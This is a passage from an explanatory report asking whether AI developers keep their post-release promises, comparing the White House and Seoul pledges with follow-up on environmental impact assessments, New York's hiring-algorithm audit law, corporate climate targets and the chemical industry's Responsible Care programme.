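# Do AI developers keep their promises to the people affected by their systems after release?

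## What have AI developers promised to do after release, and to whom?

A post-deployment commitment is a promise by an AI developer about what it will do once people are using one of its systems. The developers here are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which build large general-purpose models and release them as chatbots, coding agents and image generators, or as components that other businesses put into their own products. Most of their safety work happens before release, when they test a model and decide whether to release it.

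Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that developers test under controlled conditions for failures they already have in mind. In ordinary use, people deliberately attack a model or use it for purposes nobody planned for, and it may behave in ways that no test revealed. Companies' own monitoring misses problems too. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, are discovered only when someone who suffered them complains.

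A stakeholder is anyone the deployed system affects, including users, business customers, governments and the general public. Business customers build on the model and need to know when it changes. Other stakeholders may never have used the product, such as a person whose likeness appears in a fabricated video or a novelist whose books were in the training data.

Developers make three kinds of promise to the people their systems affect. The first is to revisit the deployment by testing the model again, watching how people use it, comparing the results with what the company expected, and changing or withdrawing the system if necessary. The second is to publish the findings, perhaps in a report on misuse or an updated system card (the document, issued with a model, that describes its tests, risks and safeguards). The third is to respond to affected people by answering complaints, correcting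 errors, removing someone's work or paying for harm. A company can do any one of these without the others, for example by re-testing a model every month without publishing the results.

### Where developers make these promises

Governments have brought companies together to sign joint pledges, which carry no legal penalty of their own. Individual developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Companies also make promises when they announce products, for instance that a control for parents or artists will follow some months after launch. After an incident, they issue statements explaining what went wrong and what they will change.

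A promise in an announcement or an incident statement can matter more to a user than anything a company signs at a summit, because it usually concerns a particular problem. But it can be harder to find later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed hundreds of company documents for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found that companies often remove pages from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. Joint pledges are fixed texts with named signatories, so they are the easiest place to see what developers have agreed to.

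### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, whose full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September and Apple in July 2024, which made sixteen. In short, the companies promised to:

1. attack their own models, with inside and outside testers, to find dangerous failures (a practice called red-teaming);
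2. work toward sharing information with governments and each other about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, from theft;
4. offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin;
6. publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, limits, safety tests and effects on society;
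7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Only the fourth commitment is mainly about conduct after release. In it, the companies accepted that a model could still have flaws after thorough testing. The second and fifth apply partly to the period when the model is in use. The sixth looks most like a promise to publish findings, but it covers a report made at release and doesn't require the companies to update that report if it later proves wrong.

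Where the July text mentions particular models, it also limits its scope to those more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Its examples of the industry's best include GPT-4 and Claude 2, so someone using GPT-4 that summer had no model-specific promise about it. Wang and colleagues note that in September the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. The new threshold covered a smaller firm's next flagship even if it trailed the industry leaders, but still excluded systems already on the market.

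None of the eight commitments has a deadline. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not agreed how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release. Wang and colleagues note that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises. By the researchers' own scoring, the sixteen companies averaged 53%.

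### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next large pledge was made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including most of the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. Others joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under headings on managing risk, accountability and transparency. Its central promise is to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below them.

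These commitments give more attention to the period after release than the White House text does, though often by implication. The companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", but the only stages they named were before training, during training and before deployment. They promised public transparency except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and they named no outside body to decide when the exception applies. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves none of them can keep the promise by saying so.

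The table sets out the clauses in both pledges that bear on conduct after release.

| Clause | Act after release | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2 | Share information on risks and on attempts to get round safeguards | Governments, other companies | None |
| White House 4 | Reward reports of weaknesses | Outsiders who find them | None |
| White House 5 | Mark AI-generated audio and images; offer tools to check them | Anyone who sees or hears them | None |
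| Seoul I | Assess risks across the lifecycle | Nobody named | None |
| Seoul II | Monitor how close a model is to a risk threshold | Nobody named | None |
| Seoul V | Monitor whether safeguards are still adequate | Nobody named | None |
| Seoul VII | Disclose how the company is carrying out its commitments | The public; governments in more detail | None |
| Seoul VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | The public, by implication | None |

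Counting eight of the sixteen clauses is generous, since several apply only in part. Most of the eight concern revisiting or publishing. The bounties come closest to a promise to respond, but they pay people who find flaws. In the two texts, the companies did not promise to answer people who complain of harm, and they promised nothing to the creators whose work they used.

The Seoul text sets only one deadline. In its opening paragraph, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Eight of the twenty signatories had still not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

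A one-page accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is more explicit about monitoring after release. As worded in the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), it commits each company to monitor its models "during training and deployment", to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the controls work, and to report to an independent committee of the company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the parties had announced no means of enforcing it.

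### What the safety frameworks add

The companies' own frameworks contain some of the detail missing from the joint pledges. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed what eleven developers' published frameworks say about monitoring after release. They found that eight explicitly mentioned bug bounties, seven monitoring users, and six channels for reporting problems. Meta's framework had no explicit entry under any of the survey's eight headings. The survey covers only what companies have written down, so a developer may well do more than its framework shows, or it may do less. A channel for reporting problems also doesn't guarantee a reply.

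Other promises are too vague to hold anyone to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they have a process for finding new kinds of risk after release. One framework received 0% on this criterion. The closest passage the paper quotes from it is about the timing of evaluations: "To be determined later depending on their future capabilities."

### Why impact assessment is a fair comparison

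Other fields have dealt with this problem for longer. Before a company builds a dam, many countries require an environmental impact assessment, which forecasts what the project will do to the river, the wildlife and the people downstream. An authority reads the forecast and approves the project, usually with conditions. Nobody can know whether the forecast is right until the water rises. The next stage, called follow-up, involves measuring the actual effects, comparing them with the forecast and the conditions, correcting what has gone wrong, and reporting the results to the authority and the public.

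An AI developer predicts a model's harms from tests, releases the model based on that prediction, and can check the prediction only against what happens afterwards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, similarly describe post-deployment assessment as comparing real-world outcomes with earlier risk analyses and looking for new risks. They add that current practice in AI is largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised.

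The comparison with dams is limited because a developer may alter an AI model many times after release, and customers may use it in ways the developer never hears about. This makes follow-up harder, but it also makes the original forecast go out of date sooner. A more serious difference is that a dam builder usually owes follow-up to an authority that could have refused the project, whereas the AI pledges above are voluntary. In that respect they are more like other voluntary corporate promises, such as climate targets. The record of environmental follow-up better shows what happens when someone has the power to insist on it.

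### How to tell whether a developer kept a promise

Here, follow-through means doing the promised act by the promised date, with evidence an outsider can check. A promise is fully testable only if it specifies all three. Without a deadline, a company can always say the work is under way. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that future pledges state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it. They also suggest a public progress report six months after signing.

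By this standard, the Seoul promise to publish a framework is the only fully testable promise in the two pledges. The required act is clear, the summit set the date, and the published framework is itself evidence that the developer did what it promised.

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on an item if its documents did not show that it had acted or if they found no documents at all. They acknowledged that some companies may have done the work without disclosing it, since the companies had never promised to publish proof, except for the reports in the sixth commitment. This is a sensible way to score disclosure, but when judging whether companies kept their promises, it helps to distinguish those that did not act from those that did not publish proof.

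| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did the act by the date, and an outsider can check |
| Late | The developer did the whole act after the date |
| Partly kept | The developer did some of it, or did it for only some of the people it named |
| Revised | The developer changed the wording, openly or not, before anyone tested the promise or before fulfilling it |
| Disappeared | The developer stopped mentioning the promise and never reported an outcome |
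| Broken | Evidence shows that the developer did not do the act, or did the opposite |
| Uncheckable | Nobody outside can tell, because the wording is too loose or the evidence stays inside the company |

If a developer misses a deadline, the promise counts as broken until the developer does what it promised, and as late after that. If a developer rewrites a promise, the promise counts as revised even if the developer keeps the new version, because the people who relied on the old version did not get what it offered.

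Developers often revise their commitments, and the changes are hard to see. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' safety frameworks, traced 710 commitments of all kinds from one version to the next, and compared the changes with each company's own account of them. Companies had not fully identified 64% of the changes that altered what a commitment required. If mentioning the general area counts as identifying a change, the figure falls to 30%. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human to review it. Zhu's corrections, however, mostly moved changes out of the fully silent category.

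The Seoul signatories also promised that if their approaches changed, they would be open about it, "including their reasons, through public updates". Anthropic has gone further than this by publishing a fully marked-up comparison for each of its last five revisions. xAI, also a signatory, revised its framework four times without giving any account of the changes, which seems inconsistent with what it signed.

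Suppose a company writes that it "will keep learning from how people use our assistant and share insights along the way". The company has given no date or specific action, so a single blog post in three years would arguably keep the promise. Under the test, this promise counts as "uncheckable", or as "disappeared" if the company stops mentioning it.

Suppose an AI developer promises to publish, by June 30, 2027, the number of complaints it received about its assistant in the first quarter of that year, the share it answered within fourteen days, and an outside auditor's letter confirming both figures. If it publishes everything on June 29, it has kept its promise. If it publishes everything in September, the promise is late. If it publishes the figures but never the letter, the promise is partly kept. If in May it rewords the promise as a plan to "share complaint data periodically", the promise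 is revised. If June 30 passes and nothing appears, anyone can see that the promise is broken.

The second company could be recorded as breaking a promise when its vaguer competitor is not, even if the second company treats the people who complain far better. Anyone who counts broken promises should therefore also count the promises that nobody could check.

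## How often is follow-up carried out after an impact assessment?

No single figure shows how often the companies behind dams, mines and housing estates do what their impact assessments promised. Researchers have been checking these promises since the 1980s, but Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues point out in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up* that each study has used its own method.

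A promise can also fail at several points. Suppose a quarry company's assessment says that a hedge will screen the site from the neighbouring village. The planning authority has to write the hedge into the permit, the company has to plant it, and someone has to check that it is alive and hides the quarry, then tell the villagers. Researchers who study only permits can't tell whether the company planted the hedge, and those who only visit the site can't tell whether the permit required it.

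People who work in impact assessment don't think the record on follow-up is good. Wasserman, Schijf and colleagues (2023) call checking and enforcement a major weakness in rich and poor countries alike in *Environmental/Social Impact Assessment Compliance and Enforcement*, a guide from the field's international professional association. That is a professional judgment, and the existing counts each cover only one or two steps between the assessment and the public report.

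### From the assessment to the permit

In England, the builder of a large project submits an environmental statement, which describes the likely damage and lists measures to limit it. A measure becomes enforceable only if the planning authority makes it a condition of the planning permission or includes it in a separate legal agreement with the builder, known as a planning obligation.

*Impact mitigation in environmental impact assessment* (Tinker, Cobb and colleagues, 2005) traced every mitigation measure from the environmental statements to the planning files for 40 approved applications in four counties in the East of England, covering 1988 to mid-2003. Of 1,650 measures, 686 (42%) became planning conditions and 133 (8%) became planning obligations. The other 831 (50%) became neither, so the builder was free to drop them.

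Some of these losses were probably harmless. A builder may have changed the design before the authority decided, so a measure no longer applied. Authorities could not write a condition for everything, and government guidance discouraged them from duplicating the work of other regulators, such as those responsible for air pollution. The authorities also added 638 conditions and 92 obligations that had no basis in the statements.

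By the study's figures, authorities left out 28% of the measures on landscape but about 60% of those on noise and on social and economic effects, which arguably matter most to the people living nearby. For quarries and waste sites, the number left out also grew over time. Before 1998, the average statement contained 11 measures that the authority did not make binding. From 1998 on it contained about 21, because consultants proposed more measures while the number that became conditions stayed at about 17. The earlier group had only seven projects, so the size of the change is uncertain.

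Tinker and colleagues worked from files and did not check the sites, so builders may have carried out some of the 831 measures without being required to. Safeguards that an AI company describes in a system card are also generally not binding unless a law or contract requires them.

### What the permits require

In *Follow-up programs*, a draft conference paper, MacKay, James and colleagues (2024) studied the next step, the permits. They searched the approval documents of 45 Canadian projects for three terms, including "follow-up" and "adaptive management", which means changing how a project runs when monitoring reveals a problem. Forty of the projects were in British Columbia and five in the Arctic territory of Nunavut, and all were approved between August 2007 and October 2023.

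| Approved under | Projects | "Follow-up" | "Monitoring" | "Adaptive management" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia and federal law | 17 | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| British Columbia law only | 23 | 30% | 100% | 83% |
| Nunavut's review board | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 45 | 60% | 100% | 87% |

The 60% is the share of approvals that use the term "follow-up", not the share of projects where follow-up took place. A company might ignore a follow-up clause, or do everything the term implies under a clause about monitoring. The search does show that the wording closely tracks the law. Canada's federal statute makes follow-up mandatory, whereas British Columbia deals with it in policy, and the term appears almost three times as often where the federal statute also applied. All 45 approvals mention monitoring, but a company can take measurements in a river for decades without anyone comparing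 the results with the forecast.

The paper, written by employees of a consultancy with contracts in this industry, also looks closely at two projects, the Mary River iron mine in Nunavut and the Site C dam in British Columbia. Using public documents, it rates both well for carrying out follow-up and publishing reports. Two selected projects are weak evidence about the other 43.

A requirement is also of little use if nobody can tell whether the company has met it. The Auditor General of British Columbia, in *An Audit of the Environmental Assessment Office’s Oversight of Certified Projects* (2011), reviewed a sample of the permits that the province granted between 1995 and 2010. Each had about ten standard legal conditions, which the auditors found measurable in permits issued after 2002. But the project-specific commitments, which numbered more than 100 in some permits, were often too vague.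 One company had "agreed to explore daycare options for local employees", which it could do without providing any daycare. Another promised "a high level of integrity" in its environmental reporting.

The Environmental Assessment Office, the provincial agency under audit, accepted the criticism. A year later it said that lawyers and compliance staff now reviewed the wording of every draft condition. Its example, printed in the Auditor General of British Columbia's *Follow-up Report* (2012), was a rule that access roads should not affect mineral licks, where hoofed animals go for salt, "as practical". In the new version, a biologist must survey the route before the company settles it, and the company may not build within 200 metres of any lick the survey finds, a limit an inspector can check with a map. The Office was assessing its own work, but in 2024 MacKay and colleagues also described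 the province's conditions as clearer and easier to enforce.

### What builders put in place

Builders can still fail to meet a precise and binding condition. For *Lost Nature*, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024) visited 42 recently built housing estates, with a total of 5,935 houses, in five English planning districts in the summer of 2024. They collected the planning documents for each estate, which specified the trees, hedges, ponds, bird boxes and other features that the builder had to provide for wildlife, then walked every street and public space and counted these features. At 38 of the estates, two people did the checking.

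They found 53% of the required features. Without trees, the figure was 34%.

| Feature | Required | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Areas of scrub | 141 | 85.5 | 61% |
| Hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Wildflower grasslands | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Insect boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The researchers gave half a point to features that were only partly there. Trees make up about three quarters of everything they counted, so the headline figure mostly reflects trees. It also gives a whole meadow the same weight as one sapling. The 34% is a better guide to how builders treated the other features, although more than half of those are bird and bat boxes.

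Wild Justice, a campaign group, commissioned the report, though the researchers say the group approached them after they had already measured the problem. The estates were not a random sample, because the researchers chose districts that published full planning records and left out estates with no wildlife features to count. They could not always tell who was at fault, because a meadow that a builder sowed correctly looks much like an ordinary lawn once a maintenance contractor has mown it every fortnight. But their marking was fairly generous. They usually counted a tree of the wrong species as present if it was native, and they counted a patch of grassland whatever its size. The results were similar across the five districts and among small and large builders, so a few bad firms are less likely to explain them.

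Planning permission legally required all of these features. The researchers say that hardly anyone had previously looked at what builders delivered, and they mention enforcement action at one of the 42 estates. The legal requirements seem to have achieved little where nobody checked that features such as bat boxes had been installed.

The two English studies show that large losses can happen both between the assessment and the permit and between the permit and construction. They don't support multiplying the two rates, half at each step, to conclude that only a quarter of measures are carried out. Most of the projects in the earlier study were quarries and waste sites, up to 36 years before the visits to the housing estates in the later one, and the two teams counted different kinds of measure.

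### Who checks, and who sees the results

At the time of the 2011 audit, British Columbia relied mostly on companies to report on their own compliance. Some reports never arrived. If a report looked complete, the Office accepted it as proof that the company had complied. The Office kept no formal record of which conditions companies had met or of the complaints it received, and it did not carry out regular inspections. It had never thought it necessary to fine a company or to suspend or cancel a permit.

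Between 2000 and 2004 the Office ran a trial in which officials and consultants checked three projects. They found that the companies were mostly complying, and they had some of the breaches corrected. The trial never became a permanent programme.

The auditors were examining the Office, not the mines and power plants it had approved, so they could not give a compliance rate for the province's 115 approved projects. The Office couldn't give one either, and it didn't evaluate whether the measures worked. A company could comply by building exactly the fish channel its permit described and still lose the fish. The public could read the companies' own monitoring reports online, but the auditors found these inconsistent and often out of date.

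By August 2012 the Office said it had fully or substantially carried out four of the audit's six recommendations. It had no dedicated compliance staff when the audit began, but by then it had five full-time posts and one temporary post. Another 169 staff in the forests ministry had authority to inspect its projects. The Office also set a public target of ten inspections for the year, which would cover fewer than one in eleven of the projects approved by April 2011, even if each inspection were of a different project.

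The two recommendations it had only partly carried out were to evaluate whether the measures worked and to give the public adequate information. MacKay and colleagues found that in 2024 inspections still concentrated on the construction period and companies did not always have to publish their monitoring results.

Wasserman and colleagues offer an explanation that applies beyond one province. The bodies that run impact assessments rarely have the power or duty to check a project for as long as it operates, and in some places their responsibility ends once the project is built. Another agency then has to take over conditions it didn't help write. Wasserman and colleagues therefore recommend involving that agency during the assessment and having it formally accept the job.

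### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Governments have only recently begun to require similar assessments of algorithms. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. These duties fall on the employer, which usually leases the software, not on the company that built it.

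The audit compares how often the tool advances candidates from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is four fifths of the men's, so their "impact ratio" is 0.8. American regulators treat anything lower as a possible sign of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so under it an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the number.

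For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each, about as long as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. In total, they obtained bias audits from 18 employers (5%) and candidate notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

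The researchers say that the five percent figure is not a compliance rate, because an employer that published nothing may not have broken the law. It may not use such a tool, or it may use one and have decided that the law doesn't apply. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's, so two employers can use identical software and only one of them be covered. Others may have sent their notices by email or posted an audit where it was hard to find. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider can't tell a breach from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed.

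Employers that published nothing are probably not all exempt from the law, but their silence doesn't show that any particular one broke it. In interviews for a companion study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then chosen not to publish it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it, because a discrimination case that relied on the published figures could cost far more than the fine. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, which the researchers put at $547,500 a year.

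Chapman and colleagues could count missing bat boxes because the planning documents stated how many there should be. New York has no comparable list of employers that must have an audit, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to say so. If it did, the absence of both an audit and a claim of exemption would suggest that the employer hadn't complied.

### Whether employers repeat the audit

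A better test is whether employers that published one audit also published the next, since most of them had presumably accepted that the law applied to them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for audits published from July 2023 until early November 2024. They found 44 reports, some covering several tools or jobs. For 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, they also found one from 2024.

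That is about half, and the true figure may be higher. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and an audit from December 2023 would not yet have been due for renewal when the search ended. The team may also have missed some audits despite searching for hundreds of hours. Several organisations replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes the two harder to compare for anyone who did not save a copy.

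Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit. An employer that did this could renew its audit on time and learn nothing about how the tool had treated applicants since. Other audits used test data instead of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real cases. In one example, the scores came from a random number generator. Employers did publish unflattering results, though, since 53% of the individual audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

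### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June of that year. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. They also made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

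The department picked the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists. All 17 problems therefore concern companies that had published something. Neither the city's review nor the state's check of it shows how many of the employers that had published nothing were breaking the law.

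The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. Rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision, and if most complaints never reach the department, it would see few whether or not employers were obeying the law.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Its commitments included routing complaints properly, reviewing bias audits more thoroughly and monitoring whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a way of finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Sources disagree on whether it could have looked for such breaches earlier. *Null Compliance* describes the law as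 giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law allows this and that the department rarely did it.

### Algorithms that governments use themselves

Public bodies also have to report on their own systems. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, but City & State (2026) reported that the city still relied on the agencies to declare them. The city's technology office responded to the State Comptroller's latest criticism by noting that the March 2026 list was the longest yet. The list could have grown because agencies became more candid or only because they bought more tools.

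Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that rates how much harm a system could do, before putting the system into use. The department must publish the result and update it when the system's functions or scope change. Counting the published assessments would not show how often departments comply, because the count would omit systems that were never assessed. To tell whether an assessment is up to date, an outsider would also need to know when the department last changed the system.

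## How often do companies keep voluntary pledges?

Most companies that set themselves a climate target for 2020 say they met it, but almost a third never reported a result. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023) followed 1,041 such companies in many countries. The targets were voluntary, like most AI pledges, but each had a number and a deadline, which makes them much easier to judge.

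The researchers used companies' answers to a yearly questionnaire from CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. Companies report whether they have an emissions target, when it ends and how much of it they have completed. By comparing one year's answers with the next, the researchers could see when a target was no longer reported. They studied only the most prominent targets, which ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

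### Kept, failed and disappeared

| Outcome | What the company told CDP | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | It had completed the target | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | It was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not completed it | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | It stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having completed it | 320 | 31% |

The journal version, which Lu (2025) summarises, has the same numbers of failed and disappeared companies.

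The 61% figure is probably too high. It relies on the companies' own reports, and the researchers counted a company as a success if it had met one target but let another disappear. They double-checked only the companies marked as failures, so any corrections could only raise the success rate. They also left out companies that had stopped responding to CDP. The classification still has some validity, because the successful companies had cut their emissions by more than the failed ones.

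Of the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 633 (88%) kept their pledges. The rate falls to 61% when the companies whose targets disappeared are included in the total.

Some of the 320 companies may have met their targets without saying so. The researchers estimated the outcomes for 117 of them that had promised to cut their total emissions and found that 63% would have missed their targets, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). That is about 74 companies, nearly as many as the 88 that reported a failure. If the same share applied to all 320, about 118 would have succeeded, and the overall success rate would be 72%. This is a rough estimate, since the other 203 companies may have done better or worse.

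A target could disappear because the company replaced it. Hyundai Motor told CDP in 2018 that it had moved its target to 2030 and 2050 to match the South Korean government's goals and the Paris climate agreement. Some of the companies' new targets may have been harder to meet. Finnair had promised to cut its emissions intensity by 17% between 2013 and 2020, but by 2019 it had made only 54% of the planned cut. It warned in that year's sustainability report that it would probably miss the target. It reported no outcome for 2020, by which time it had new targets for 2025 and 2045.

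Only 15% of the 320 companies dropped their targets in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain why most of the targets disappeared. The 320 companies were more likely than the successful ones to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years. But they had cut emissions by about as much, so a company that drops its target may still be working to cut emissions.

### What happens to a company that fails

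Few of the 88 companies that missed their targets drew attention to it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them. In 26 of these reports, the company acknowledged missing its target, but only 16 did so in plain words. Some companies wrote about their targets for 2030 or 2050 instead. The researchers found twelve press releases about targets that companies had met and none about targets they had missed.

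A search of two news databases found coverage of only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had already disclosed the miss in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared.

They then looked for a reaction from investors. CDP released the 2020 results to investors on October 11, 2021, so the researchers compared each company's share price with the wider market from the day before until three days after. Neither prices nor trading volumes moved more than chance could explain. They also examined shareholder proposals, the tone of environmental news coverage and rating agencies' environmental scores. To account for general trends, they compared the changes at companies that failed with those at companies that succeeded, and again found no significant penalty. But when they separated hard targets from easy ones, one agency's scores were about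 5% lower for companies that had missed an easy target.

With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small effect. Headlines said outright that two of the three companies in the news, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, would miss their goals. Over the following days, their shares fell by about 4% and 6% relative to the market, and both received shareholder proposals on environmental matters the next year. Two cases are too few to show that publicity caused this, but they fit the researchers' suspicion that companies escape consequences because hardly anyone notices their failures.

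Companies benefited from setting the targets. After they first reported a target, the tone of their long-term environmental coverage improved by 1.3%, and their scores from two rating agencies rose by 2.1% and 3.9%. The gains were small, but the researchers found no matching loss when a company missed its target.

In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, a later study of 2,417 announcements, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) found that share prices tended to fall when a company announced an emissions target, and fell further when its disclosures were more credible. The companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more. Investors apparently expected those companies to spend money on keeping their pledges, so not every voluntary pledge is empty.

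The researchers ask whether companies should announce in advance the day they will publish results, as they do with their earnings. AI developers get publicity when they sign a pledge at a summit or the White House, but those pledges contain almost no deadlines, so journalists seldom have a later date to look for results.

### The chemical industry's promise

Sometimes a whole industry makes a pledge without any numerical target. American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main trade association made participation in the programme a condition of membership.

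Members agreed to ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes told companies what to do without setting required results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the reports. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

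King and Lenox could test the programme because American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions. They used data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

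Companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that did not. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some of the study's estimates more slowly. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A typical member could therefore have reported substantial progress, and only the comparison with non-members suggests that the programme had little to do with it.

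King and Lenox acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew attention to them. If so, the programme did some good that comparing the two groups would not show.

A later study of pollution had a similar result. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined the programme and those that didn't. It estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent non-member plants.

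The same two economists found much better results on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method put the number prevented at 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Companies may have had more reason to keep this part of the promise, because an explosion damages their own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

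From 2005, the association required members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. A company can be certified as having the required management practices without evidence that it pollutes less.

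Other voluntary programmes have been stricter than Responsible Care. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 voluntary environmental programmes and found that participants' environmental performance depended on how rigorous a programme's internal rules were. An average across all such programmes would therefore be of little use for judging any particular one.

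### Did the pledge make the difference?

A company can meet a target for reasons other than its pledge. It may have chosen a target it was going to reach anyway, or a new law may have forced the change. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers need to estimate what the company would have done without it.

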